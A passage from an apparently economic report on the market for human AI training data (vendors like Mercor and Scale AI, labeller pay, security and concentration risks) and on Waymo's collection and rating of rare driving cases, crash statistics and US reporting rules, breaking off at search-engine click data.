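Redwood hired its labellers through another company. Large AI developers usually do the same, buying from *data vendors*, which recruit labellers and sell their judgements. Lu (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, cites estimates that outside providers do 69% of labelling work and that each leading developer spends about $1 billion a year on human data.

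### From developer to vendor to labeller

One of the largest vendors is Mercor, a San Francisco company that three college dropouts founded in 2023. 周 (2026), in *揭秘Mercor*, a Chinese profile of the company, describes how it fills an order:

1. The developer notices a weakness, such as repeated mistakes in one kind of contract analysis, and orders tasks that target it.
2. Mercor advertises for people with the right background. An AI system interviews them, and they do a paid trial.
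3. One expert writes a task and a *rubric*, a checklist for scoring answers to it. Another expert approves the task, sends it back or discards it.
4. The developer uses the task to test or train a model. A person or another AI system scores the model's answers against the rubric.

In one advertisement, Mercor sought bilingual experts in Chinese law with an advanced law degree and at least two years' practice in China. It offered $70 to $80 an hour for at least 20 hours a week over about two months.

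Rubrics partly solve the problem Christiano described, that feedback on a system's behaviour is hard to reuse. A lawyer who spends a few hours on a rubric can indirectly score thousands of answers. But if the lawyer leaves something out, all those scores are wrong in the same way.

Experts sometimes have to build the rare case themselves. For a test of software repair, engineers wrote 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system logs and mixed in 10 to 20 lines that showed a fault.

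Expert labelling is very different from the work that made the industry large. According to *Who's making the most money in AI?*, Scale AI grew to be worth nearly $14 billion by spreading labelling work across several hundred thousand people worldwide, who prepared data for online shops, language models and self-driving cars. In early 2024, Scale asked Mercor to find it 1,200 software engineers, which put two intermediaries between the developer and the engineer. Some engineers complained about pay and management, and Mercor began selling to developers directly.

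Developers turned to professionals because many tasks have no automatic test. A computer can check whether a program runs, but judging a legal analysis takes someone who can tell whether it cites the right clause or overlooks a serious risk. The change has also reached platforms for ordinary online work such as Prolific, a British company, where experts now make up 30% of participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

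### What labellers earn

Pay ranges from the minimum wage or less to $1,000 an hour. The rates below come partly from Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg article from November 2025, and partly from a job board's *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026).

| Date | Work | Pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Start-up chief executives and venture capitalists, at Surge AI | Up to $1,000 | Slashdot |
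| November 2025 | Range of Mercor's contract roles | $20–$185 | Slashdot |
| April 2026 | Entry-level labelling | $15 | Lu |
| October 2026 | Civil rights lawyers | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| October 2026 | Condensed matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
| October 2026 | Software engineers | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| December 2026 | Median of 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms | $50 | AITraining.jobs |

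These are mostly advertised rates, and a high rate doesn't guarantee many hours. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives Mercor's average rate in October as $110 an hour, so the average contractor would work about 1.2 hours a day. The figures are rough and come from different months, but they suggest that the work is a side job for the typical contractor.

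Expert labelling still pays some people very well. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) quotes a Mercor contractor who expected never to earn as much again.

The people who screen the most disturbing material have been among the worst paid. In 2023, Time magazine reported that Kenyan employees of the vendor Sama took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide so that OpenAI could train a filter. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, so the labellers received 11 to 16% of the price, although Sama said the price also covered supervisors, quality checks and overheads. Workers told Time the material had traumatised them, and Sama ended the work in early 2022, eight months early.

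Mercor passes on far more to its contractors, about two-thirds of its revenue. If that share applies to both workers, a developer pays roughly $165 for an hour that earns the contractor $110, and $600 for an hour that earns the lawyer $400.

### Whether pay follows the value of the information

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives the same median advertised rate, $90 an hour, for testing and safety work as for maths and science, based on roles open to US residents in the four weeks to 4 December 2026. The comparison is rough, but if pay followed the value of a judgement, people who look for rare and dangerous failures should earn more than people who write ordinary maths problems.

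Platforms differed on whether they offered higher pay for safety work or for maths and science. AfterQuery advertised $150 for safety work and $114 for maths and science, and Handshake AI advertised $95 and $75 respectively. Alignerr advertised $63 for safety work and $100 for maths and science. Mercor's median for safety work was $50.

Equal pay doesn't prove that safety work is underpaid, because most hours of searching find nothing. If a failure is worth $50,000 to the developer and takes 1,000 hours to find, an hour of searching is worth $50 on average. If it is worth $1 million, an hour is worth $1,000. But a tester paid the median of $90 an hour would earn the same in both cases.

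The other explanation is that pay follows what people could earn elsewhere. This accounts for the Kenyan wages much better than the value of the labels does. Each label was highly reusable because OpenAI could apply the filter to an enormous number of messages, but the labellers' pay reflected the local job market.

It also fits professional rates, though less closely. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, median annual pay in 2024 was about $151,000 for lawyers, $166,000 for physicists and $133,000 for software developers, or $73, $80 and $64 an hour for full-time work. Labelling pays more in all three professions, as one would expect for short contracts without benefits. But the physicists earn the most in their ordinary jobs, while the civil rights lawyers can earn more than twice as much as the physicists for labelling. This may be partly because lawyers in private practice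 can bill clients several hundred dollars for an extra hour, which most physicists can't do. Each labelling rate also comes from a single listing, and the lawyers' rate is a maximum.

A worker's other job options don't fully explain their pay either. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account that Wired published in 2026, describes an offer of $70 an hour for an "expert" project. The same person, with the same job prospects, also qualified for annotation projects that paid the minimum wage. Far more people can do the annotation, so a vendor only has to offer enough to attract the people who will accept the least.

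Rates for similar work also vary too much between platforms to be a good measure of value. In the typical kind of work open to US residents, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. The widest gap was in law, medicine and finance, where Surge AI's median was $300 and Volga Partners' was $24. That category mixes very different jobs, but narrower ones have large gaps too:

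| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of these gaps reflect seniority, difficulty and the countries where each platform hires. The job board earns referral fees, so it has a reason to attract applicants but no obvious reason to exaggerate the gaps.

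The rates look much closer to the minimum experts would accept than to what their judgements are worth to developers. They depend mainly on how many people can do a task and what those people could earn elsewhere. The value of the judgements matters indirectly, because a developer won't pay a lawyer $600 an hour unless it expects to gain more than that. Measuring the gap between pay and value would require knowing how much each kind of judgement improved the models, which developers have little reason to publish.

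An hourly rate is also a poor guide to what a rare case costs. If labellers earn $90 an hour and review one case a minute, finding a rare case by random search when R is 10,000 costs $15,000 in labellers' pay. The developer pays $22,500 if labellers receive two-thirds of the price. A better search method would reduce that cost much more than a modest pay cut would.

### Projects that end without notice

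*You Could Be Next*, Josh Dzieza's feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 people who do this work. 科技迷M (2026) published it in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*. One interviewee, who used the name Katya, joined several hundred people writing questions and rubrics for a client that Mercor didn't name. The project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. A later project was almost the same, except that she also had to find questions the model couldn't answer. She got no extra time for each task, and the pay was $8 an hour lower.

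Almost everyone Dzieza spoke to said that, as projects went on, requirements rose while time limits and pay fell. A retail expert had eight hours to find a task the model would fail, then five, then three and a half. Someone who still needs eight hours but can charge for only three and a half earns 44% of the advertised rate, so $50 an hour becomes $22. One worker, afraid of losing the job, turned off the time-tracking software and finished tasks unpaid.

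The retail expert instead asked chatbots what would make them fail. The developer is paying the expert to find weaknesses nobody has noticed, but a model will probably suggest ones that people have already written about.

A much larger project, which involved short videos from Meta, ended in November 2025. Contractors told Forbes that its chat group had held more than 5,000 people. Some had been earning $21 an hour and were then invited to another project at $16. Mercor disputed the reporting, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, later said the company had told recruits that the project was temporary.

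For rare cases, developers need a few people who will still be available in a year, even though they also benefit from hiring thousands for a few weeks. Labellers learn from feedback which subtle cases they tend to miss, and the vendor learns how to recalibrate their answers. If the team breaks up, the next team has to start again. Even the Chinese-law role would pay badly with long unpaid waits. At $70 an hour and 20 hours a week, it pays $1,400 a week, or $11,200 over eight weeks. One screenwriter in Dzieza's feature heard for five weeks that a project was about to start. A wait like that before the eight weeks would reduce the average to about $860 a week.

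The effect of a project ending depends on whether the labellers have other work. EconoTimes mentions a radiologist who labels data alongside a medical job and earned as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week. If a project ends, the radiologist loses some income but keeps reading scans, so the expertise remains available. A screenwriter whose profession has stopped hiring may have to move into another field.

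Developers could instead pay specialists to stay available. Hourly projects don't pay labellers for time spent waiting, and labellers can avoid that loss only by leaving. If a developer needed a particular specialist for 40 hours a year, at unpredictable times and $200 an hour, the specialist would earn $8,000 a year and have little reason to keep time free. A retainer of $500 a month would add $6,000 a year. Without the specialist, finding and training a replacement might take three weeks, and if an unresolved failure cost $10,000 a day, the delay would cost $210,000.

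### Mercor's customers

*Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (The Information, July 2026) reported that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it, or $559 million, came from developers of large AI models. Mercor told potential investors that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and newer developers such as Thinking Machines Lab.

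Gross revenue is everything customers pay, including the money that goes to contractors. According to a Chinese summary of the same report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), contractors receive about two-thirds. That would be about $409 million in six months, or $16 million a week, which is fairly close to the $14 million a week that Mercor disclosed in May.

The Information warned that Mercor's business would suffer if any of the big AI firms switched to a rival. The 91% of revenue comes from a group of customers, so the figure doesn't show how much Mercor depends on any one of them. If three firms contributed equal shares of it, each would account for about 30% of revenue, and losing one would cost Mercor $186 million over six months.

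Mercor expects to depend less on model developers, forecasting that they will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, when it hopes to sell much more to other large companies. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was 27% last year and 33% in the second quarter, and the company forecasts 56% by 2030. At that margin, contractors could receive at most 44 cents of each dollar that customers spend, compared with at most about 67 cents now. Hourly pay need not fall, because Mercor may sell more software and ready-made data.

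Supply is harder to measure. Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing and Handshake AI compete with Mercor, and AITraining.jobs lists openings on 60 platforms. A developer who needs general labelling has plenty of choice, but one who needs 20 specialists in an obscure field next week may have very little.

### Power over wages

A buyer has power over wages if it can cut pay without losing many workers. Economists measure this by the *elasticity of labour supply*, written ε, which is the percentage of its workforce that a buyer loses when it cuts pay by 1%. In the standard model, a buyer that maximises profit will pay

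*wage = value of an extra hour × ε / (1 + ε)*

If ε is 4, workers receive 80% of the value of an extra hour. If ε is 0.5, they receive a third.

There is direct evidence that ε is very low for simple online tasks. Arindrajit Dube and colleagues estimated in 2020 that it was about 0.1 on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Taken literally, this means a buyer would pay only 9% of the value of an extra hour. Workers on that site can choose among many buyers, so pay can be low even when no single buyer controls the market.

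Professional labelling may be different. A lawyer with clients can easily refuse a bad offer, but someone who has lost their job often can't. Futurism (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, describes job-seekers turning to Mercor in a weak labour market. Dzieza's feature cites figures from Handshake, which also runs a job site for people early in their careers. In August 2025, the site had 16% fewer advertisements than a year earlier and 26% more applications for each.

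Secrecy strengthens the vendor's position. Mercor's contractors often know a project only by its code name, and those who work out who the client is can't tell anyone, even colleagues. This makes it hard for them to find out what the same work pays elsewhere, which may be one reason rates for similar work stay so far apart.

Buyers' power over wages could explain the pay cuts, but pay would also fall in a competitive market if more people wanted the work or developers valued it less. If buyers do have this power, it could belong to the developers, who decide when projects end, or to the vendor, which sets pay and decides who stays. The evidence that buyers have power over wages is therefore strong for simple tasks but only suggestive for expert work.

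### When Meta bought half of Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, in a deal that valued the company at around $29 billion. Meta also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and key members of his team (*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*), and put Wang in charge of its new "superintelligence" unit. Meta's stake carried no voting rights, and Scale said it would remain independent and protect its customers' data.

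Scale's customers were Meta's rivals, and several left or cut back. Odgers' *The AI researcher wars* reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI began to cut ties. Reuters reported at the time that Google was Scale's largest customer and had planned to spend about $200 million with it that year. That was nearly a quarter of Scale's 2024 revenue of about $870 million. Reuters also reported that Microsoft and xAI were looking to pull back. OpenAI had been reducing its orders before Meta's purchase, so the purchase doesn't fully explain why OpenAI left.

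A month later, Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff. Its new chief executive blamed changes in demand and the rapid expansion of its AI-training business the year before.

The customers had good reason to worry, because orders for human feedback reveal a lot. If a developer suddenly orders thousands of judgements on one kind of medical question, the vendor can infer that the developer's model does badly there. Orders for rare cases reveal even more, since they list the failures that a developer fears most. Even if no files leak, someone who remembers last year's orders and now works for a rival knows a good deal.

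Customers acted on this risk, which makes it the best documented in the market, but none has shown that Meta learned their secrets. The damage to supply seems to have been limited, because other vendors were ready to take the work. Odgers mentions sharply higher demand at Turing and Appen, and Mercor grew enormously over the following year. But a developer that leaves a vendor loses access to labellers who know its rules, and those people are hardest to replace for rare cases.

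Meta kept buying from other vendors, so owning almost half of one evidently didn't meet all its needs. Five months after the deal, it was the client, or at least the source of the videos, for the Mercor project that ended suddenly.

### The attack on Mercor

Mercor suffered a *supply-chain attack* in March 2026, in which an intruder gets in by tampering with software or services that the victim relies on. According to 茄子, citing Wired, Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by late July. Dina (2026) went further in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, writing that Mercor had lost its business with Meta because of the breach.

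茄子 doesn't specify what the attackers took. The danger is easy to see from what a vendor like Mercor handles:

- tasks, rubrics and model answers that developers have paid for and may use to test models
- instructions that reveal what each developer is trying to fix
- contractors' CVs, interviews and screenshots of their work

If a test leaks, the developer can no longer trust a good score, because a model may have trained on the answers. Known-answer items and sentinel tasks would also lose their value, because a labeller who has seen the list can answer those carefully and rush through the rest. A developer can replace an ordinary question cheaply, but 116 verified rare cases might have cost more than $1 million to find.

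The attack shows that one intrusion can expose several competing developers to the same risk. It is weaker evidence that a vendor's failure would interrupt their work. Meta stopped working with Mercor, but in July Mercor was still presenting OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to investors as top customers. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in June to $3 billion at the end of October. Customers may have judged the breach minor, or they may have had no better vendor to switch to.

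Sama's early exit in 2022 is a clearer case of lost supply. OpenAI had the money to continue but lost its labellers because Sama no longer wanted the work. That could easily happen again with disturbing material, which few vendors want to handle.

A single failure at Mercor could probably affect more developers in the future. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants Chinese model developers as customers.

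### The same blind spots in several models

If several developers hire the same labellers, their models may learn the same mistakes. Suppose each group of labellers has a 30% chance of overlooking some new kind of harm. If three developers use separate groups whose mistakes are independent, the chance that all three groups overlook it is 2.7%, compared with 30% if the developers share one group.

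Sharing labellers makes developers miss the harm together, though the average number who miss it is 0.9 either way. This matters to anyone who uses one company's model to check another's, or who assumes that a danger must be small because no developer has reported it.

There is good evidence for part of this mechanism. In the blood-cell experiment, classifiers mostly reproduced the bias of the people who had labelled their training data. There is also evidence that developers share labellers. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) presents it as an advantage that AI developers and other businesses "draw on the same expert network". But there is no evidence that models from different companies have the same blind spot *because* they share labellers. They also train on much of the same internet text, which could produce the same mistakes.

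Researchers could test this by giving the same known-answer items to labellers from several vendors. If labellers at different vendors miss the same items, buying from more than one vendor does little good. Researchers could then check whether models whose developers share a vendor fail on the same items more often than other models do.

Labels bought from two vendors may be less independent than they appear. Labellers often look for work on several platforms at once, so the same person may supply both the first and second opinions. Because vendors keep their clients and workers confidential, the developer may never find out.

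### The case for large vendors

A large vendor can find people whom a developer could not easily find alone. If one professional in 10,000 has the right experience, a network of 50,000 contains about five such people, and a network of five million contains about 500. Mercor says its network has more than five million experts. Only about 30,000 work in a given week, so the larger figure counts the people Mercor could contact rather than those it employs.

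A large vendor could also retain rare specialists more easily than any single developer could. A specialist whom one developer needs for two days a month can't live on that work, but if ten developers each need two days, the vendor can offer a full-time job. The interrupted projects in Dzieza's feature suggest that large vendors mostly don't offer such steady work, at least to the people he interviewed.

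Vendors also say they can judge which labellers are good. Felicis, one of Mercor's investors, quotes co-founder Adarsh Hiremath as saying the market needed "a talent assessment offering". A vendor that has seen someone's work on 20 projects knows more about their error rates than a developer who has only read their CV. With enough known-answer items, the vendor could properly recalibrate each labeller's answers, which was difficult on DiagnosUs because each person had answered so few.

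The argument is sensible, but most of the evidence for it comes from the vendors and their investors. The vendors' growth shows that developers find the service useful, but not that the labels are accurate, especially on rare cases that the buyer can't easily check. A developer can test accuracy by sending each vendor the same set of verified cases, without revealing that they are a test, and comparing their errors.

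Developers can also use a vendor's recruiting while depending less on the vendor. Mercor offers an "open box" arrangement in which it finds, screens and manages the experts, while the customer keeps control of the data and can work with the experts directly on its own systems. A breach at the vendor would then expose less, and a rival that bought the vendor would learn less. The developer would also know who its labellers are, so it could invite back those who are good at recognising a rare failure.

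## Driverless cars and the few firms that hold rare road data

Data vendors sell the time of people who can recognise a rare case. With self-driving cars, the case itself is harder to get than someone who can recognise it, because a company usually has to drive a long way before it encounters one. Companies have been collecting such cases since at least 2009, when Google began testing self-driving cars. That project became Waymo, which now runs a driverless taxi service in more than a dozen US areas.

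### How a fleet finds rare cases

In Waymo's public data, each car has eight cameras that each take ten pictures a second. Together they take 288,000 pictures an hour, far more than anyone could look at.

Engineers can program a car to save a recording after a *trigger*, such as hard braking, a swerve, or a move by another driver that the software had rated very unlikely. Triggers are cheap, but they miss mistakes that don't show up in the measurements. For example, a car that drives smoothly into a closed lane may not set one off. Companies can also search their stored recordings for a kind of case that nobody had thought of when the car was on the road.

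Another source of rare road data is remote assistance, such as when Waymo's cars contact a human agent for information in difficult or uncommon situations. Saving these requests is a form of uncertainty sampling, so it misses errors that the software makes confidently, such as mistaking a closed lane for an open one.

People then check what the search has found, throw out the ordinary scenes, and label or rate the rest.

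### From 6.4 million miles to a few hours

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a public dataset of rare driving scenes by searching its recordings. Waymo's software had already marked the vehicles, people and road layout in them, so the researchers could write rules to search for situations such as a cyclist losing control nearby or an animal on the road. They also used a language model to search for scenes with unusual objects.

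In a test on recordings of 6,391,012 miles of driving, the search picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of these, about 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the total. Measured by distance, R is therefore about 3,100.

The search made human review affordable. At an average of 25 miles an hour, watching all the recordings at normal speed would take about 256,000 hours and cost $5.1 million at $20 an hour. Watching only the selected miles would take 276 hours and cost about $5,500.

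However, the 0.03% includes only the rare cases that the search found. Even if people watched 3,000 random miles that the search had rejected and found nothing rare, the search could plausibly have missed as many as 6,400 rare miles, three times as many as it found.

The finished dataset contains 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each. Xu and colleagues report a total of about 12 hours, although 4,021 clips of that length would last 22 hours.

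### Rating more than one path

For each scene, labellers find the earliest moment when the critical event is visible. A model generates up to 64 paths the car could take over the next five seconds, and software narrows these to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. Labellers pick three, including at least one that is good driving.

Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct two for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They can deduct more if a path has several faults.

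To test a driving model, the researchers compare its planned path with the three rated ones after three seconds and after five. At 25 miles an hour or more, a plan matches a rated path after three seconds if it is within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres forwards or backwards. After five seconds, the limits are 1.8 and 7.2 metres. A plan within the limits gets that path's full rating. Outside them, the score is:

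*score = rating × 0.1^(distance / limit − 1)*

The formula uses whichever direction is further over its limit, and a plan at twice that limit gets a tenth of the rating. The researchers take the best score from the three paths at each moment, average the scores for the two moments, and raise any result below 4 to 4.

The usual alternative is to measure how far the plan is from the one path the recorded car took. Suppose a crate falls onto the road in front of a car travelling at 25 miles an hour, and the recorded car moves 3 metres sideways to change lanes. Raters give this path a score of 10, stopping behind the crate 8, and driving into it 2.

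| Model's plan | Distance from the recorded path after 5 seconds | Score using the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Change lanes | 0 m | 10 |
| Stop behind the crate | 35 m | 8 |
| Drive into the crate | 3 m | 4 (the minimum) |

Distance alone ranks hitting the crate far above stopping safely. The ratings rank the plans correctly because they record that two quite different responses are acceptable and that a small departure from one of them is unacceptable.

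Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between distance error and the rating-based score across 19 entries in Waymo's public competition. One entry had among the smallest distance errors but a lower rating-based score than most other entries.

Ratings of several paths are also easier to reuse than most feedback on a system's behaviour, because a new model's plan can be scored automatically if it is close to a rated path. But a good plan that is far from all three rated paths still gets only 4, the same as a crash. The score also ignores what happens between three and five seconds, so a plan that is in the right place at both times could go through an obstacle in between and still get full marks.

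### How many miles are enough

A company can also judge its cars by their crash record. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. If *F* is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives:

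*n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)*

US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. At that rate, cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Showing that the cars are *better*, or estimating their death rate precisely, takes much longer. Measuring their injury rate takes fewer miles because injuries are far more common than deaths.

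| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million |

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is more than every figure in the injury column but less than every figure in the deaths column.

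By this method, a fleet with no deaths would need about 275 million miles, a fleet with one death about 435 million, and a fleet with two about 578 million. Waymo acknowledges that its cars haven't driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes, and it doesn't report fatal crashes separately.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, or 82% fewer. That is about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo's cars were in three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected for human drivers. Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large.

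The size of the improvement depends on the comparison. Waymo's benchmark uses police records from the areas where its cars drive, adjusted for the neighbourhoods they visit and for unreported injuries. Waymo's rate is only 13% below RAND's national figure for 2013, which was 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, but that comparison is unfair because the national figure includes freeways and rural roads and leaves out unreported injuries.

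The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently reached a similar result. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. The reduction in all police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, based on a small sample.

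A good average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose Waymo's cars always mishandled a situation they met once every million miles, and one in 100 of those mistakes injured somebody. The mistake would have happened about 271 times and caused about three of the 180 injury crashes, too few to notice in the total. The record also combines all of Waymo's past software versions, so it can't rule out a fault introduced by a recent update. The crash comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo's cars have driven too little on freeways.

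Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies would need other kinds of evidence, such as simulations. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. At one death per 92 million miles, a company would wait a long time to meet each of these situations on the road. But a company can't find mistakes that only a computer would make by replaying human drivers' crashes.

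### The freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a motorist filmed a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department found cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action. The ban covers both passenger service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

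Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had offered it, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had stopped freeway rides in California over safety problems, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

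Waymo already knew about situations like these. The search rules for its 2025 dataset covered road closures for construction, people in uniform directing traffic, and emergency vehicles blocking the road. So collecting examples of a rare kind of case doesn't guarantee that the software will handle the next one.

One possible reason is that a familiar situation can be much rarer in a new setting. If one mile in 1,000 passes a construction closure and one mile in 50 is on a freeway, one mile in 50,000 has both, assuming the two are independent. A company could have thousands of examples from city streets and very few from freeways.

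The Highway 101 incident also involved three cars at once. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so one car's misreading of a closure, unlike a human driver's, can repeat across the fleet until somebody closes the road properly or stops the cars.

Such problems have also persisted away from freeways. In July 2026, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, described a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the agency wanted companies to address the interference quickly.

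### What companies have to report

Waymo says that nobody crashed or got hurt at the Highway 101 closure. If so, federal rules didn't require the company to report the incident, because they cover only crashes.

NHTSA introduced these rules in 2021. Companies originally had to report the most serious crashes within one day and send an update after ten, according to Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). In 2023 the agency added a five-day deadline for some less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023).

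The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. For driverless cars, it works like this:

- Companies have five days to report a crash if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, requires a tow truck, or involves a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.
- Other crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, companies must still report a crash if the driverless car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.
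- The rules apply if the driving system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended.

A company that fails to report can face fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but companies can ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. The written account is the most useful part for anyone trying to learn from a crash. For example, Understanding AI's article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews Waymo's reports of 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag.

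Some commenters on the rules in 2026 wanted companies to report more. NHTSA declined in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), partly because reporting near-misses would add to companies' work. It estimates that the current rules take the industry 19,208 hours a year, after changes that removed at least 5,639 hours. At $100 an hour, they cost companies less than $2 million a year. Reporting every near-miss could cost much more, since near-misses are far more common than crashes, but reporting a few well-defined kinds, such as driving into a closed road, might not.

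NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It also plans to ask for public comment on how to test driverless cars and measure their safety, according to a notice on the Office of Management and Budget's website.

### What a newcomer lacks

Waymo publishes more than the rules require. Anyone can download its mileage in each area, a list of its crashes and the figures behind its comparison with human drivers. This helps outsiders check Waymo's safety record, but rivals can't use the list of crashes to train their own cars.

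A newcomer can train on the 4,021 public clips. Other researchers have already built on them, and *HERMES* (2026) added its own descriptions of the rare situations. But Waymo has released its raters' scores for only 479 of them, and the clips by themselves may not help much. In one of Waymo's tests, training on the clips raised a model's score from 7.14 to 7.22.

The gap is larger for new cases. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million driverless miles by the end of March, so its cars drove about 50 million more in the next three months. At that rate, they meet a situation that occurs once every 10 million miles about every 18 days. RAND's imaginary fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night, would meet it about twice a year. Waymo would need almost six years to collect 116 examples, the number of cancerous cells in the DiagnosUs known-answer set. The smaller fleet would need 53 years.

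A newcomer also lacks the experience that makes the recordings useful. Waymo knows which situations to search for, has software that finds many of them, and has trained people to rate them. But a newcomer could partly make up for its smaller fleet by running simulations or sending its cars to places where rare situations are more common, such as roads with a lot of construction.

### Whether companies should share

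Companies have good reasons not to share their recordings. Driving millions of miles is expensive, and a company would have less reason to collect recordings if it had to give them to its rivals at once. The recordings show people's faces, number plates and movements, and they could be used against the company in court. They may also be less useful to a rival whose cars have different cameras or sensors.

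The case for releasing recordings is that people outside the company can be injured while its software learns. Suppose five companies must each meet some situation ten times before their software handles it reliably, and one encounter in 20 injures somebody. Learning separately takes 50 encounters and causes 2.5 injuries on average. If the first ten recordings could teach all five companies, the average would be 0.5. Most of the people spared injury would not be customers of any of these companies, so the companies have too little reason to consider this benefit.

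The privacy objection is weaker for descriptions than for video. A company could describe the layout of a road closure, the positions of the cones and workers, and what the car did wrong, and rivals could recreate the scene in a simulator. Airlines already pool reports of rare failures without publishing every detail of the flight. The commercial objection is harder to answer, because a good description of a rare case gives a rival information it would otherwise have to drive millions of miles to get.

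## Search engines and the advantage of seeing rare queries

Waymo's rivals may struggle to catch up because they see fewer rare situations. A US court has examined in detail whether a similar advantage protects the market leader in search. In *United States v. Google*, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. For more than a decade, Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make it the default search engine. These deals helped Google see far more queries than anyone else, especially rare ones.

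### Clicks as cheap labels

When somebody skips the first two results and clicks the third, the search engine gets a rough judgement that the third was better. Engines also record how long people stay on a page and whether they come straight back. *A Framework for Evaluating the Retrieval Effectiveness of Search Engines* (2015) describes using this data as cheaper than paying people to judge results.

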